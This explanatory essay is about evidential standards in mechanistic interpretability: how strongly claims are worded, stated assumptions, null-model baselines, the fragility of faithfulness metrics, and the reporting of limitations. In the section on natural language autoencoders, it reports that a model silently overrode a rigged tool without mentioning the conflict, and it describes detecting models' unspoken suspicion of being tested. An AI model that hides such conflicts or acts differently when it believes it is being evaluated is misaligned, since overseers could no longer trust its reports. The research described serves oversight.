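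There is also the claim that the circuit *performs* the task as described. Joshi and colleagues count causal scrubbing as a method that can support such claims, but the circuit did much worse on that test than on the faithfulness test. The most ambitious wording therefore has the weakest support. For an abstract, I would settle on the rung of intervention:

*We present a circuit of 26 attention heads in GPT-2 small that, with the MLP blocks left in place, reproduces 87% of the model's average preference for the correct name on template sentences.*

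This is longer and duller than the original, but a reader can check every part of it.

### How often the wording outruns the method

Joshi and colleagues also ran a pilot study of the claim-evidence gap, the distance between what the wording asserts and what the method can establish. They had Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic language model, pick out 186 claims from 50 papers dated 2021 to 2026 and assign one rung to each claim's method and another to its wording. One claim was purely conceptual and had no method to score. Of the other 185, 99 (53.5%, 95% interval about 44% to 63%) had wording that readers could take as stronger than the method allowed. Most of these were one rung too high, typically because authors had described patching results with words like "performs" or "the circuit". Another 23 were two rungs too high, as when a probing result is described as "the model encodes".

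The 16 papers that set out to find circuits did worst, with an average rate of 64%. The seven papers on practical applications averaged 35%. Joshi and colleagues cite a paper on probes for monitoring a deployed system as a good example, because its claims are about how well the probes work and not about what happens inside the language model.

The rate was nearly the same in abstracts (53.3%) as elsewhere (52.9%), even though abstracts leave little room for qualifications. Joshi and colleagues take this as a sign of a convention across the field. The similar rates also mean that an author can't solve the problem by toning down only the abstract.

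The 53.5% figure is uncertain. When seven language models labelled the same claims under standard conditions, their rates ranged from 34% to 66%. That range is wider than the statistical interval, which reflects only the choice of papers. Claude Opus 4.5's own rate in this rerun was 42%. Agreement about the rung of the wording fell below the threshold the team had set in advance. Human checking was limited to 43 claims from 12 papers, which the team compared with the originals, and 84% of those claims needed no correction. The papers were also not a random sample.

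Joshi and colleagues also coded claims strictly. They treated "may encode" as "encodes", and they counted a definite article against a paper even if its discussion section included the caveat that other circuits might exist. They did this to measure what someone skimming the paper might take away. When they no longer counted against papers the 12 claims whose gap came only from a definite article or a conventional verb, the rate fell to 47%.

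They warn against citing the result as evidence that the field's findings are untrustworthy. One paper, which they don't name, describes its work as "fully reverse-engineering" an algorithm. That wording is too strong on their scale, yet several groups have replicated the paper's findings. Readers may misunderstand a result because of how it is worded, but the wording isn't evidence about whether the result is true.

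### Stating what the claim assumes

A claim worded at the right strength can still depend on unstated assumptions. *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (Lin and Liu, May 2026) argues that authors should state their identification assumptions, which are the conditions under which an experiment establishes the causal claim. For activation patching, one must assume, among other things, that the chosen parts account for all the routes by which the model produces the behaviour, that patching doesn't activate a route that is normally inactive, and that the measure captures the behaviour of interest. A high faithfulness score doesn't show that any of these assumptions hold.

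Lin and Liu take their model from economics. Economists still argue about causes, but they expect a paper to say which assumptions its causal claim needs, so critics know what to attack. The proposal for interpretability has five parts:

1. Say in the abstract whether the claim is about a cause or an association.
2. If it is about a cause, name the strategy that supports it.
3. List the assumptions in a numbered section, with reasons for believing each one.
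4. For each core assumption, test it, show how the conclusions change without it, or say what finding would count against it.
5. Discuss what happens to the conclusions if the main assumptions fail.

Lin and Liu examined 30 papers to show that few disclose their identification assumptions, and found that none had a dedicated section on them. This evidence is weaker than it sounds because two people coded the papers from titles, abstracts and basic details such as the venue, and an abstract can hardly reveal whether the paper has such a section. A smaller audit of ten papers, which included searches of the main text, also found no dedicated sections, but six of the papers discussed the assumptions in part. Lin and Liu chose those ten deliberately and only one person coded them, so they don't offer the figures as estimates for the whole field.

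The two coders agreed on whether a paper had disclosed its assumptions for only 57% of the 30 papers. Lin and Liu conclude that authors don't state assumptions clearly enough for readers to recognise them. That may be right, but a vague coding rule or the limits of abstracts could also explain the disagreement.

They use the indirect object paper as an example, and complain that Wang and colleagues never engaged with the possibility of parallel routes. This seems unfair, because Wang and colleagues discovered the backup heads, which are a parallel route, and designed their completeness test to find missing parts. The proposal would have changed the presentation. Wang and colleagues would have had to state a numbered assumption such as "the 26 heads include every important route", and report under it that their own search had found serious gaps. That result was already in the paper, but this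 format would have made it harder to miss for a reader who remembered only the 87%.

### Claims about what a head does

Names like "name mover head" are also claims, in compressed form. Researchers typically assign such a name after finding that removing the head damages a behaviour, that they can read relevant information from its activations, and that restoring its original activation repairs the damage. *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (Quirke, June 2026) tests whether these three results justify concluding that the head carries a computation that would also work in another prompt.

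The experiments used three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters (from the Qwen, Llama and Mistral families) and simple tasks involving arithmetic, comparisons, digits, dates and times. In one case, Quirke removed five heads from the Qwen model. The log-probability of the right answer fell by 1.875 when the model added or subtracted times, compared with at most 0.486 on other kinds of task. Restoring the leading head's activations while the model read the prompt reversed 82% of the drop. By the usual standards, this was good evidence that the head played a role in time arithmetic.

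Quirke then copied the head's activation from a prompt asking for addition into a matching prompt asking for subtraction. The log-probability of the addition answer rose by 1.209, but the corresponding rise was 1.338 in a control where both prompts asked for the same computation. The patch had moved some general context from one prompt to the other. Without the control, Quirke could easily have reported that the head carries "addition".

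Eight of the heads and groups of heads in Quirke's main comparison also passed the first three tests, but none transferred a computation cleanly. In a separate experiment on Qwen, a direction that clearly distinguished addition from subtraction never made the model give the other operation's answer in 32 attempts each way.

These negative results have limits. The full transfer test covered roughly 8 of the 15 combinations of model and task. Quirke also checked whether the method could detect a transferable state where one was known to exist. When the prompt left the task open, the vector raised the success rate from 27% to 80%, but it had no effect when the prompt asked for the opposite task. The method succeeded against an explicit instruction only in a tiny purpose-built model, and in only one of three training runs. So these heads may contain a transferable state that the test missed,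 or the state may be elsewhere in the model.

Whatever the answer to that question, the claims "removing this head damages time arithmetic" and "this head carries the operation to perform" need different experiments. The evidence on the S-inhibition heads in GPT-2 small comes closer to supporting a claim of the second, stronger kind, because Wang and colleagues transferred signals between sentences, though only between sentences of the same type.

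### Words borrowed from psychology

Role names at least sound technical, but Anthropic's interpretability team has also used terms that readers associate with human minds, including "introspection" in 2025, and "emotion concepts" and "global workspace" in 2026. Readers may infer a much stronger claim from these terms than the authors intended.

Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, report representations of emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5. The word "concepts" matters because a model could represent the concept of fear, and that representation could influence its behaviour, without the model being afraid. Anthropic's version for the public, *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), goes a little further and suggests that models may naturally develop machinery that "emulates aspects of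 human psychology, like emotions". Despite the hedging and the word "emulates", a hurried reader could easily remember only the emotions. Luo Lab, a Stanford neuroscience group, thinks the experiments show that something like psychiatric monitoring could be useful for language models, but calls it debatable whether they can teach us about emotion in brains. Other researchers distance themselves from a word by putting it in quotation marks, as in the title *Do LLMs “Feel”?*, but this leaves unclear what the word means instead.

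*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) has the most ambitious of these titles. Global workspace theory is an account of consciousness in the brain. It holds that many specialised processes run unconsciously in parallel, and that information becomes conscious when it enters a shared workspace of limited capacity, which broadcasts it to all of them.

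Gurnee and colleagues looked for something similar in language models, mainly in Claude Sonnet 4.5. For every token in the vocabulary, they calculated which direction in a layer's activations makes the model more likely to produce that token, now or later. They averaged this effect over a thousand prompts to separate what the model is generally ready to produce from what it happens to produce in one context. They called the method the Jacobian lens, after the matrix of derivatives it uses, and called the space these directions describe the J-space.

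The J-space mattered for more than speech. In one experiment, the model read a Spanish passage and the researchers swapped the direction for "Spanish" with the one for "French". When asked which language the passage was in, the model answered French, and it gave "Bonjour" as the word for hello. But it continued the passage in Spanish. The swap affected the model's reports and reasoning but not the more automatic task of continuing a text.

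The introduction is more cautiously worded than the title. Gurnee and colleagues claim there that the J-space has many of a workspace's functions and some of its structure. They don't claim that the model has the brain's full architecture, since a transformer has no obviously separate specialised processors and no recurrent loops. They also think the Jacobian lens captures the underlying structure only approximately, and they take no position on whether the model has subjective experience.

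Anthropic invited outside experts to comment, and published the results alongside the paper. Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026), in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, show how many different claims one title can contain. Patrick Butlin and three colleagues, who study the possibility of consciousness in AI, separate three of them:

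- Some representations are available for report and flexible reasoning. They find the evidence for this strong.
- These representations form a unified stream, held together by shared mechanisms. They see signs of this but aren't convinced.
- The stream has the structure that global workspace theory describes, with specialised modules that all receive its contents. The paper doesn't establish this.

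Their doubt about the stream shows how a method can make a claim look better supported than it is. The Jacobian lens selects directions for their influence on later output, so finding that these directions have a broad influence is less surprising than it seems. They might also all exert it by different means. Even so, Butlin and colleagues don't object to the term "global workspace". They call the results the most significant evidence of consciousness in language models that mechanistic interpretability has produced, but they are highly uncertain whether these models have experiences.

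The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache are the most enthusiastic. They call the finding a landmark, but they also list differences from the brain. For example, they say that the sudden, all-or-nothing entry of information into the workspace has not yet been fully demonstrated. They helped develop the theory and so have a stake in it, which makes their list of differences more useful to a reader than their praise.

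Nanda, the third commentator, divides the paper differently, into four claims. He is persuaded that models have a space for storing intermediate results, and his team replicated the core findings on an open model, Qwen 3.6 27B. He is also persuaded that the lens finds this space better than an older method does, and somewhat persuaded that the lens will be useful in practice. He offers no strong opinion on the analogy with a global workspace, which he considers the least interesting of the four claims. His own terms for the space, "cognitive space" and "working memory", are also psychological.

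The title thus asserts the claim with the least agreement behind it. "Language models have a small set of representations they can report and reason with" would have matched the strongest evidence. But the borrowed theory did help the team decide which properties to look for, and Dehaene and Naccache used it to suggest further tests. In one, the model had to avoid naming an implied concept, and removing that concept from the early part of the J-space made it fail about five times as often, although it could still name the concept when asked. A term that leads to risky predictions belongs in a title more than one that only makes a result sound familiar. It still needs a sentence near the start of the text about which parts of the human meaning don't carry over. Readers of Anthropic's post for the general public, *A global workspace in language models* (2026), need that sentence most, because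 the post begins with what people are consciously aware of as they read.

### Is this too strict?

Joshi and colleagues largely concede that specialists already know what these words mean. "Encodes" is often shorthand for "is decodable from", and "the circuit" for "the circuit we found". They say that their strict coding doesn't distinguish this shorthand from claims meant literally. But they worry about people outside the field, who increasingly rely on interpretability when making decisions about safety.

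The convention is also less settled than the reply assumes. Joshi and colleagues classify "encodes" as a counterfactual claim in their codebook, but their checklist for authors gives "X encodes Y" as an example of association. If even one careful paper uses the word in both senses, readers can't be expected to guess which is meant. "Mechanistic" is ambiguous too. Saphra and Wiegreffe cite psychological studies in which people preferred explanations that included a causal mechanism, which suggests that readers will tend to interpret ambiguous wording as causal.

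Authors can define the shorthand once and keep using it, or write "is decodable from" where that is what they mean, which adds two or three words.

A more serious objection is that strict standards burden exploratory work, where researchers report something odd before they understand it. Joshi and colleagues ask authors to match their words to the evidence they have, which requires no new experiments. They say that their checklist isn't meant to discourage exploration or raise the standard for publication. Lin and Liu ask for more: a numbered section and some test or analysis of each core assumption. This is reasonable for a paper whose main claim is causal, but a lot to ask of a short note about an unexpected feature. Lin and Liu exempt papers that make no causal claim, and they recognise that a compulsory section could become boilerplate.

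Careful wording makes exploratory results easier to publish because a weaker claim needs less evidence. You can publish "A probe can read the user's language from layer 10, and we haven't tested whether the model uses it" after an afternoon's work. If you wrote "The model encodes the user's language in layer 10" instead, a reviewer may ask for another month of experiments.

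## What evidence lets a reader judge the claim?

A well-worded claim can still be false, and readers can only find out from the evidence. They are at a disadvantage because they see only a handful of examples and scores from months of experiments. Much of what a sceptical reader needs to know is therefore how the authors chose them.

### Chosen examples and random ones

Cherry-picking means showing only the examples that make a claim look best, and researchers can do it without meaning to. Someone who has looked at 200 attention patterns will remember the clearest ones and put those in the paper. *Highly Opinionated Advice on How to Write ML Papers* treats case studies as especially vulnerable to cherry-picking. It asks authors to say how selectively they chose their examples and, ideally, to add some randomly chosen ones.

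Suppose a team has found a feature in a sparse autoencoder that seems to stand for sarcasm. The team could print the three most striking sentences that activate it, then ten drawn at random from all the sentences that activate it, and report how many of the ten are sarcastic. A separate sample of sarcastic sentences would show how often the feature fails to activate when it should. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) recommends checking for such misses, because another feature may have absorbed some cases of the concept. If the claim is about prompts, readers need to know how many the team tried, where they came from, and how many showed the effect.

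An existence proof needs only one trustworthy example. But if a team searched 1,000 prompts for a striking effect and found it in only one, they should at least check that the effect persists when the prompt is reworded, because a search that large can turn up flukes.

Readers also need to know the sample size and how much the results vary from case to case. Many fields accept a result if its p-value, the probability of a result at least as extreme when there is no real effect, is below 0.05. Nanda thinks this is too lenient. He cites a study of 103 replication attempts in psychology, in which 74% of findings with p-values up to 0.005 replicated, but only 28% of those between 0.005 and 0.05. In exploratory work he distrusts anything above 0.001, because there are so many possible hypotheses. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, so a team that tested each at the 0.05 level should expect about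 seven false positives if none mattered.

### The case for looking before counting

In *Reflections on Qualitative Research*, Olah and Jermyn (2024) doubt that more statistics would make interpretability more rigorous, and argue that researchers in such a young field should treat qualitative results as first-class evidence. They use the example of Anscombe's quartet, four small datasets that have the same mean, standard deviation and correlation but look very different when plotted. Any summary number hides most of the data. Researchers in mature fields can accept this because they know what their standard measurements leave out, but interpretability researchers often don't know whether a measure tracks the property they care about. Olah and Jermyn describe some papers as a kind of cargo-cult science because they define a doubtful measure and then evaluate it very carefully, with error bars.

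They give an example from their own team's work on tanh regularisation, a change to the training of sparse autoencoders. The summary statistics looked very promising, and the researchers realised that the statistics were misleading only when they later inspected the features.

They also argue that a single number can be enough to choose between two known theories, such as rival accounts of gravity, but is much less useful when nobody has thought of the right theory yet. A physicist in the 1800s who listed possible sources of the Sun's energy would have missed nuclear physics.

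Readers also need to tell a real qualitative result from wishful thinking. Olah and Jermyn suggest looking for a "signal of structure", meaning structure in the observations that could only have come from the object of study, not from measurement or another source. When Robert Hooke saw cells through a microscope, the pattern was far too detailed to be noise or a flaw in the lens. It would have been convincing even if he had first looked at hundreds of dull things and not mentioned them. Olah and Jermyn see the same quality in the weights between curve detectors in InceptionV1, an image classifier, where the pattern is clearly present even if people disagree about what it means.

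By Olah and Jermyn's argument, cherry-picking is no objection if the observation is striking enough. Ruling out other sources of the observed structure is much harder. They give saliency maps as a counterexample. Some saliency methods produce beautifully structured images, but most of the structure comes from the original photograph, so the images alone tell us little about the network. Olah and Jermyn also concede that it is extremely easy to fool oneself with qualitative research.

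### Real patterns with the wrong explanation

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, ran into this problem while trying to work out what individual neurons in BERT, a Google language model, represent. They ran many sentences through the model and looked at the ones that activated a given neuron most. For neuron 221 in the last layer, the top sentences from the question-and-answer site Quora were questions about the meaning of songs. The top sentences from Wikipedia began with dates and described historical events, while those from novels described people taking things out of a coat, a pocket or a briefcase.

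To see how common this was, the team used 624,712 sentences from four datasets and had two annotators look for patterns in sets of ten. Some sets contained the top ten sentences for a neuron, others contained the top ten for a random direction in the activations, and the rest contained random sentences. The annotators knew which dataset the sentences came from, but not whether the set was random. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the 25 sets for neurons and 82% of the 33 sets for random directions, but in only 14% of the 29 sets of random sentences. Neurons averaged 2.5 different patterns across the four datasets.

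So chance doesn't explain the patterns. But arbitrary directions produced them as often as neurons did, so it is doubtful that they show what a neuron has learned to detect. Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the patterns partly to annotator error but mainly to the layout of BERT's activations. The model places similar sentences close together, so the sentences furthest along almost any direction include some related ones. Each dataset also occupies its own region, so the same direction picks out different sentences in each. Testing on a second dataset exposed the illusion, which printing random Quora sentences beside the top ten would not have done. The team recommends that researchers always test on several datasets.

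Interventions can mislead too. Activation patching can copy only a subspace, meaning one or a few directions in the activations. If this changes the output as though a feature had changed, researchers may conclude that the model uses that subspace to represent the feature. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed that the patch may instead have activated a dormant pathway, one that plays no part in the behaviour when the model runs normally.

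An example with two activations, *x* and *y*, shows how this can happen. Suppose *x* is 1 when the feature is present and −1 when it is absent, but nothing later in the model uses *x*. The output depends on *y*, but *y* is always 0. A researcher patches the diagonal direction, which mixes *x* and *y* equally, from a run at (1, 0) into a run at (−1, 0). The difference between the runs is (2, 0), and its component along the diagonal is (1, 1). Adding that to (−1, 0) gives (0, 1). The patch has moved *y* to a value it never normally takes, so the output changes.

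Patching *x* alone would not have affected the output, and neither would patching *y* alone, because *y* is 0 in both runs. A reader who saw these two results beside the first would know that something was wrong. Makelov and colleagues think subspace patching needs additional evidence to show that the model uses the patched subspace, but they don't reject the method.

### What a random network can score

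Sparse autoencoders often have tens of thousands of features, too many for people to interpret by hand, so researchers have a language model write an explanation of each feature and then test the explanation. In one common test, they give a language model the explanation and pieces of text with certain words marked, and the model judges whether the marked words are the ones that activate the feature.

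In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) checked whether high scores on this test depend on the network having learned anything. They trained autoencoders on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on versions of those models with random weights, then scored 100 randomly chosen features from each autoencoder. As a control, they fed the trained model a new random vector for every word, so that its inputs carried no consistent meaning. In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random networks overlapped, while the control scored near chance. The gap between trained and random networks was wider in the smaller models.

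The random networks tended to have features for single words or parts of words. One of them responded to "Stark" in "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark", but the automatic explanation described nouns for individuals or entities with authority over something. Anyone who read those three examples would notice the problem, which supports Olah and Jermyn's view of summary numbers. Heap and colleagues found a more informative number, which measures how widely a feature's activation is spread across different words. It rose in later layers of the trained networks, as expected if features were becoming more abstract, but not in the random networks. The team concludes that a high average score isn't enough to show that autoencoders find something meaningful in trained models, though it doesn't claim that they find nothing.

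*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that researchers should make such comparisons routinely. The title refers to a 2009 study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in the salmon's brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because the analysis tested many places without correcting for the number of tests.

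The paper recreates this with a BERT model with entirely random weights. On 300 sentences from film reviews, some components of the activations correlated with sentiment, with p-values below 0.05, and a probe could predict the sentiment to some extent. The paper acknowledges that this is an easy case, since the usual correction for multiple tests would remove the correlations. Results that are well above chance but no better than a random network's are harder to catch. A random network still passes on information about which words are in a sentence, and a probe can use this to predict sentiment even though the network has learned nothing about it.

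The proposed remedy is to run the same analysis on a null model, a system that lacks the mechanism, and report both results. A fully random network tests whether training made a difference, and shuffled labels test whether the probe could have fitted anything. Many of these checks need no retraining. Twenty random versions are enough for a basic test, because by chance alone the real model would beat all twenty at most one time in 21, or just under 5%.

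Comparison with a null model can't show which of two explanations is right if both beat it. According to the paper, this is the deeper problem, because networks often have several mechanisms that could each produce the behaviour, like the backup heads in GPT-2 small. Authors should report every explanation that fits, though in a large model it is hard to see how they could list them all.

The paper disagrees with Olah and Jermyn less than it seems to, because it exempts exploratory work. They focus mostly on working out which hypotheses to consider, while the paper is about testing those hypotheses afterwards. A striking picture is a good reason to propose a hypothesis. To count as strong evidence for that hypothesis, the picture should disappear when researchers repeat the analysis on a random network and persist when they repeat it on a different dataset.

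### Strong baselines

Doing better than a random network is still a low standard. To judge a claim that a method is useful, readers need to see it compared with a baseline, which is a simpler or standard alternative. Nanda complains that researchers often show only that their technique gets decent results. Such results support the claim that the technique works at all, but don't give anyone a reason to use it.

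The baseline also has to be good. Researchers naturally put more effort into an exciting new method than into the baseline, which might do much better with a different prompt or more careful tuning. Authors should say what they did to improve their baselines. If their method combines several changes, they should also remove one change at a time to show which ones matter.

When the claim is an explanation, the natural baseline is a simpler explanation, like the smaller circuit in the indirect object paper.

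### One circuit, many faithfulness scores

The indirect object circuit's faithfulness score of 87% depends on how Wang and colleagues performed the ablation. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, tested the same circuit with other methods that seemed just as reasonable. The table shows whether each change raised or lowered the score.

| Choice | Original method | Alternative | Score |
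|---|---|---|---|
| What to ablate | Whole heads | Individual connections between parts | Much higher |
| What to put in its place | Average over sentences with three unrelated names | Activation from a single such sentence | Lower |
| Positions in the text | Treated separately | Treated alike | Lower |
| Sentences in the average | About seven per template | More | Higher |
| Order of calculation | Average first, then take the percentage | Take percentages first, then average | Much higher |

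When Miller and colleagues ablated connections and treated positions separately, the median score was well over 100%. They found this concerning because this version of the test best matches the circuit Wang and colleagues had proposed. A score above 100% means the circuit's output favors the correct name more strongly than the full model's does, so the circuit presumably leaves out something that weakens this effect.

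The last row of the table concerns the order of the arithmetic, which can change the score. Suppose the full model's logit difference is 4 on one sentence and 1 on another, while the circuit's is 3 and 2. Both average 2.5, so the circuit scores 100%. But if we calculate a percentage for each sentence first, we get 75% and 200%, which average 137.5%.

The scores also varied a lot between sentences. The middle half of the scores spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few outliers were in the tens of thousands of percent. The circuit did better on sentences like "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the repeated name comes first, than on sentences where it comes second. Miller and colleagues conclude that the circuit matches the model on average but not on many individual sentences.

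Most of these choices have no correct option, because the ablation partly defines the task. If researchers set the activations of heads outside the circuit to zero, they also destroy the information that makes the model expect a name, so the circuit has to include the parts that supply that information. If they replace the activations with averages over similar sentences, that information survives, and the circuit only has to pick the right name.

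Miller and colleagues demonstrate this with tiny transformers that implement known programs. In one, the only useful information a connection carries is each token's position, which is the same for every input. Setting the connection to zero breaks the model, but replacing its value with the one from another input makes no difference. Whether the connection belongs to the "true" circuit therefore depends on the ablation. Three automatic methods for finding circuits had seemed to make mistakes on these models, but they recovered the circuit perfectly once the team defined the correct circuit using the same kind of ablation as the methods.

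For readers to interpret a faithfulness score, authors should therefore report:

- whether the circuit consists of layers, heads, neurons or features
- whether they ablated whole parts, single connections or complete paths through the model
- what they put in place of the original activations, including how many sentences they averaged over
- which positions in the text they ablated
- whether they removed information from a normal run or restored it to a corrupted one
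- whether they intervened on the circuit or on everything outside it
- the performance measure and the order of averaging
- the spread across prompts and the worst cases.

Miller and colleagues compared seven earlier papers and found that each used a different combination of the first six. Readers should therefore be wary of comparing circuit scores across papers.

A written description usually leaves some of these details unclear, which is a good reason to publish the code. Nanda advises authors to check that the code runs on a fresh machine, link to the data and model weights, and include a notebook that demonstrates the main parts.

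### Thresholds fixed in advance

Because the method has so many options, researchers could keep adjusting it until the score looks good. They can guard against this by deciding beforehand what result would count as a success. A numerical threshold makes it obvious when a claim has failed. Barez and colleagues note recent calls for interpretability claims to be falsifiable and reproducible.

McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, set four thresholds before analysing a 104,448-parameter transformer that processes bracket sequences, for example by counting how many brackets are still open. The proposed explanation was a simplified version of the network with a documented role for each part. It had to reproduce the network's output probabilities (divergence below 0.0001) and weights (error below 0.001), and predict the effects of patching and of ablating individual parts (correlation above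 0.99 in each case).

The explanation missed the first threshold by a factor of 1.74 and met the other three, but McCann acknowledges that those three passes mean little. The weights matched because McCann had built the simplified network from the trained one. The two prediction tests became circular when McCann changed the method for predicting effects. McCann had planned to use attribution patching, a fast approximation, but its predictions correlated negatively with the measured effects in three of five networks. The replacement method is mathematically guaranteed to give almost the same answer as the ablation it is supposed to predict.

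The thresholds were more useful when McCann applied the explanation of one network to others trained from different random seeds. This time the correlations were only 0.52 to 0.69, a clear failure against the target of 0.99. Without a threshold, someone could easily have called them moderate support. McCann's search for the cause of the failure led to the paper's main finding, that the networks' activations differ by what looks like a random rotation.

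The rotation also explains why a standard measure was misleading. By that measure, 98% of the autoencoder features in separately trained networks matched, but an autoencoder trained on one network reconstructed another's activations less accurately than using their average would. After McCann rotated the activations to align them, the autoencoder worked almost as well as on the network it was trained on.

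Fixing a threshold in advance doesn't help if the test can't fail. Authors should explain what result would have failed the test, and disclose any change they made to it after seeing the data, as McCann does.

### Checking one method with another

If readers distrust a method, ten more experiments with the same method won't reassure them. Nanda suggests asking how well one could predict the second experiment's result from the first's. If one could predict it very well, the second experiment adds little. Even a weak test can be worth including if it is different enough from the others. For example, reading some of the data by hand can reveal a flaw that doesn't show up in the summary statistics.

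Relying on one approach can also leave readers unable to resolve a disagreement. *A Toy Model of Universality* and the follow-up paper that contradicted it both passed peer review. According to Lan and colleagues, a third study found that each was partly right, but that their methods were too different to compare directly.

Independent checks were especially important for *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026), which presents a method developed at Anthropic that trains two copies of a language model. One copy learns to describe an activation in words, and the other learns to reconstruct the activation from that description. The training rewards accurate reconstruction but doesn't require the description to be true. A substantial share of the checkable claims in the descriptions are false, including quotations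 that don't appear in the input text.

The team therefore used the descriptions to form hypotheses and tested those hypotheses in other ways. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. When it answered one in Russian, the descriptions suggested that the model had become fixated on the idea that the user's first language was Russian. The prompt mentioned vodka, but the model still answered in Russian when the team changed this to champagne. In five conversations that each switched to a different language, the descriptions mentioned that language long before the switch and hardly ever mentioned other foreign languages. The team then searched the training data and found prompts translated into English whose answers were still in the original language. This check is the most convincing because the flawed training data exist whether or not the descriptions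 are accurate.

In another case, the team asked the model to solve an arithmetic problem with a tool they had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out the answer in advance and relied on it. The team checked this with an attribution graph, a diagram of which features influenced the output, and found that the precomputed answer had outweighed the tool's result.

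Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also report checks that worked less well. To test whether the model plans its rhymes, they changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in a description, converted both versions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's own activation. This succeeded only about half the time, and some of the resulting lines were odd. Replacing the whole activation had no effect on Opus 4.6. In a separate experiment, a similar edit was more effective than a random one at changing how the model responded to a hint about rewards. However, the team warns that the original behaviour is fragile and doesn't appear to replicate through Anthropic's public interface.

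The hardest claim to check is that the descriptions can reveal when a model suspects a test but doesn't say so, because nobody can observe the suspicion directly. The team therefore tested three predictions. The descriptions should mention testing more often during evaluations than in ordinary use, more often when researchers steer the model towards the idea that it is being tested, and less often when they make the prompts more realistic. The results agreed with all three, although several of the differences in the last experiment were within the noise.

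The team also estimated the error rate from ordinary use. The measure flagged 2 of 50 internal coding conversations, both about designing evaluations, and the team treated this 4% as an approximate noise floor. The flagging rate was above 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those the model never voiced suspicion. To check the language model that graded the descriptions, two of the researchers graded 186 by hand and agreed with it 97% of the time. The measure did poorly on one evaluation, in which the model had an opportunity to blackmail an engineer. The model voiced suspicion there more often than the measure detected it, apparently because the team had sampled only 50 tokens from each long response.

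Case studies can't establish how often a method helps, so the team also compared AI agents that had different sets of tools and were asked to find the root cause of a model's deliberately trained misbehaviour. Before grading all the results, two researchers graded 22 of the agents' reports by hand, adjusted the automatic grader until it agreed with them, and then froze it. Agents with the new method could succeed without access to the training data, and did better than the baseline agents when they had all of it. But when agents could search only the data from the first stage of training, ordinary search worked well and the new method added nothing. In another experiment, the team used its method to prepare models for answering questions about activations, and found that a simpler preparation that used fewer resources was often just as good.

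## How should limitations and failed hypotheses be reported?

Authors know much more about the weak points of their work than readers can learn from the paper. They remember which prompts they gave up on and which explanation they believed at first. *Highly Opinionated Advice on How to Write ML Papers* gives this as a reason to document limitations in good faith. But "limitations" can refer to several kinds of information, and readers need each kind for a different purpose.

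### Four kinds of limitation

Work on the indirect object circuit has examples of all four. Wang and colleagues studied one small model on sentences from 15 templates, a limit of scope. They searched for bad cases and found sets of heads that showed the circuit was incomplete, a known weakness of the evidence. Their first ablation suggested that the heads that detect repeated names hardly mattered, an idea they later had to drop. After publication, Miller and colleagues found that the faithfulness score changed a lot when they measured it in other reasonable ways.

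| Kind | What a useful statement contains | Where it belongs |
|---|---|---|
| Limit of scope | The models, tasks and prompts tested, and the nearest case where the claim is known to fail | Title or abstract, with details in the main text |
| Known weakness of the evidence | The size of the problem, the claim it affects, and any check the authors made | Beside the result, and in the abstract if it could overturn the headline claim |
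| Dropped hypothesis | Why it was plausible, what counted against it, and how thorough the test was | Main text if readers will think of it themselves, otherwise an appendix or companion post |
| Error found after publication | The statement that was wrong, its replacement, and which conclusions survive | Wherever people find the original claim |

A limitations section that lists only limits of scope, such as the need to test larger models in future work, is easy to write, but it doesn't help readers judge whether the claim is true for the model in the paper.

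Dropped hypotheses need the most context. As Nanda points out, a project can fail because the researchers were unlucky or made mistakes, so readers learn little from a failure unless they have some evidence that the researchers were competent. "We tried probes and they didn't work" could describe an afternoon spent on one badly chosen layer or a month of careful tuning.

### A weak statement and a strong one

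Suppose a team uses a sparse autoencoder to find the features behind some behaviour. The autoencoder's reconstruction of the activations is never exact, and the team wants to acknowledge this. A weak version would be:

*Our sparse autoencoder does not perfectly reconstruct the model's activations.*

This is true of practically every sparse autoencoder, so it tells readers nothing about this one. Here is a stronger version, with invented numbers:

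*When we replace the activations at layer 12 with the autoencoder's reconstruction, the model's loss on ordinary text rises from 3.0 to 3.3. The missing information may matter to this behaviour, so our list of features is probably incomplete. The ablations in Section 4 change the original activations directly, so they don't depend on the reconstruction being accurate.*

Readers now know how large the error is, which claim to trust less, and which result it leaves alone.

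The choice of unit matters too. Loss measures how badly the model predicts the next token. If setting the whole layer to zero raised the loss to 12, the team could also write that the autoencoder "recovers 97% of the loss", which sounds close to perfect. Bushnaq (2024) complained in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* that figures like this were giving people outside the field the wrong impression. He estimated that inserting one of the best autoencoders of the time at a single layer usually reduced a model's performance to about that of a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the compute. He also noted that a rise in loss from 1.5 to 2.0 is far worse than one from 4.5 to 5.0, although the two look the same on a linear scale.

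Nanda replied that this seemed true, but that converting to compute is difficult because the right curve is hard to find. He typically uses the change in loss. If a paper gives the loss before and after, readers can do any conversion they trust.

### Saying how often a method works

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) used attribution graphs to study Claude 3.5 Haiku. They say in the introduction, before presenting any case studies, that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They add that the paper's examples are successes, and that even these capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

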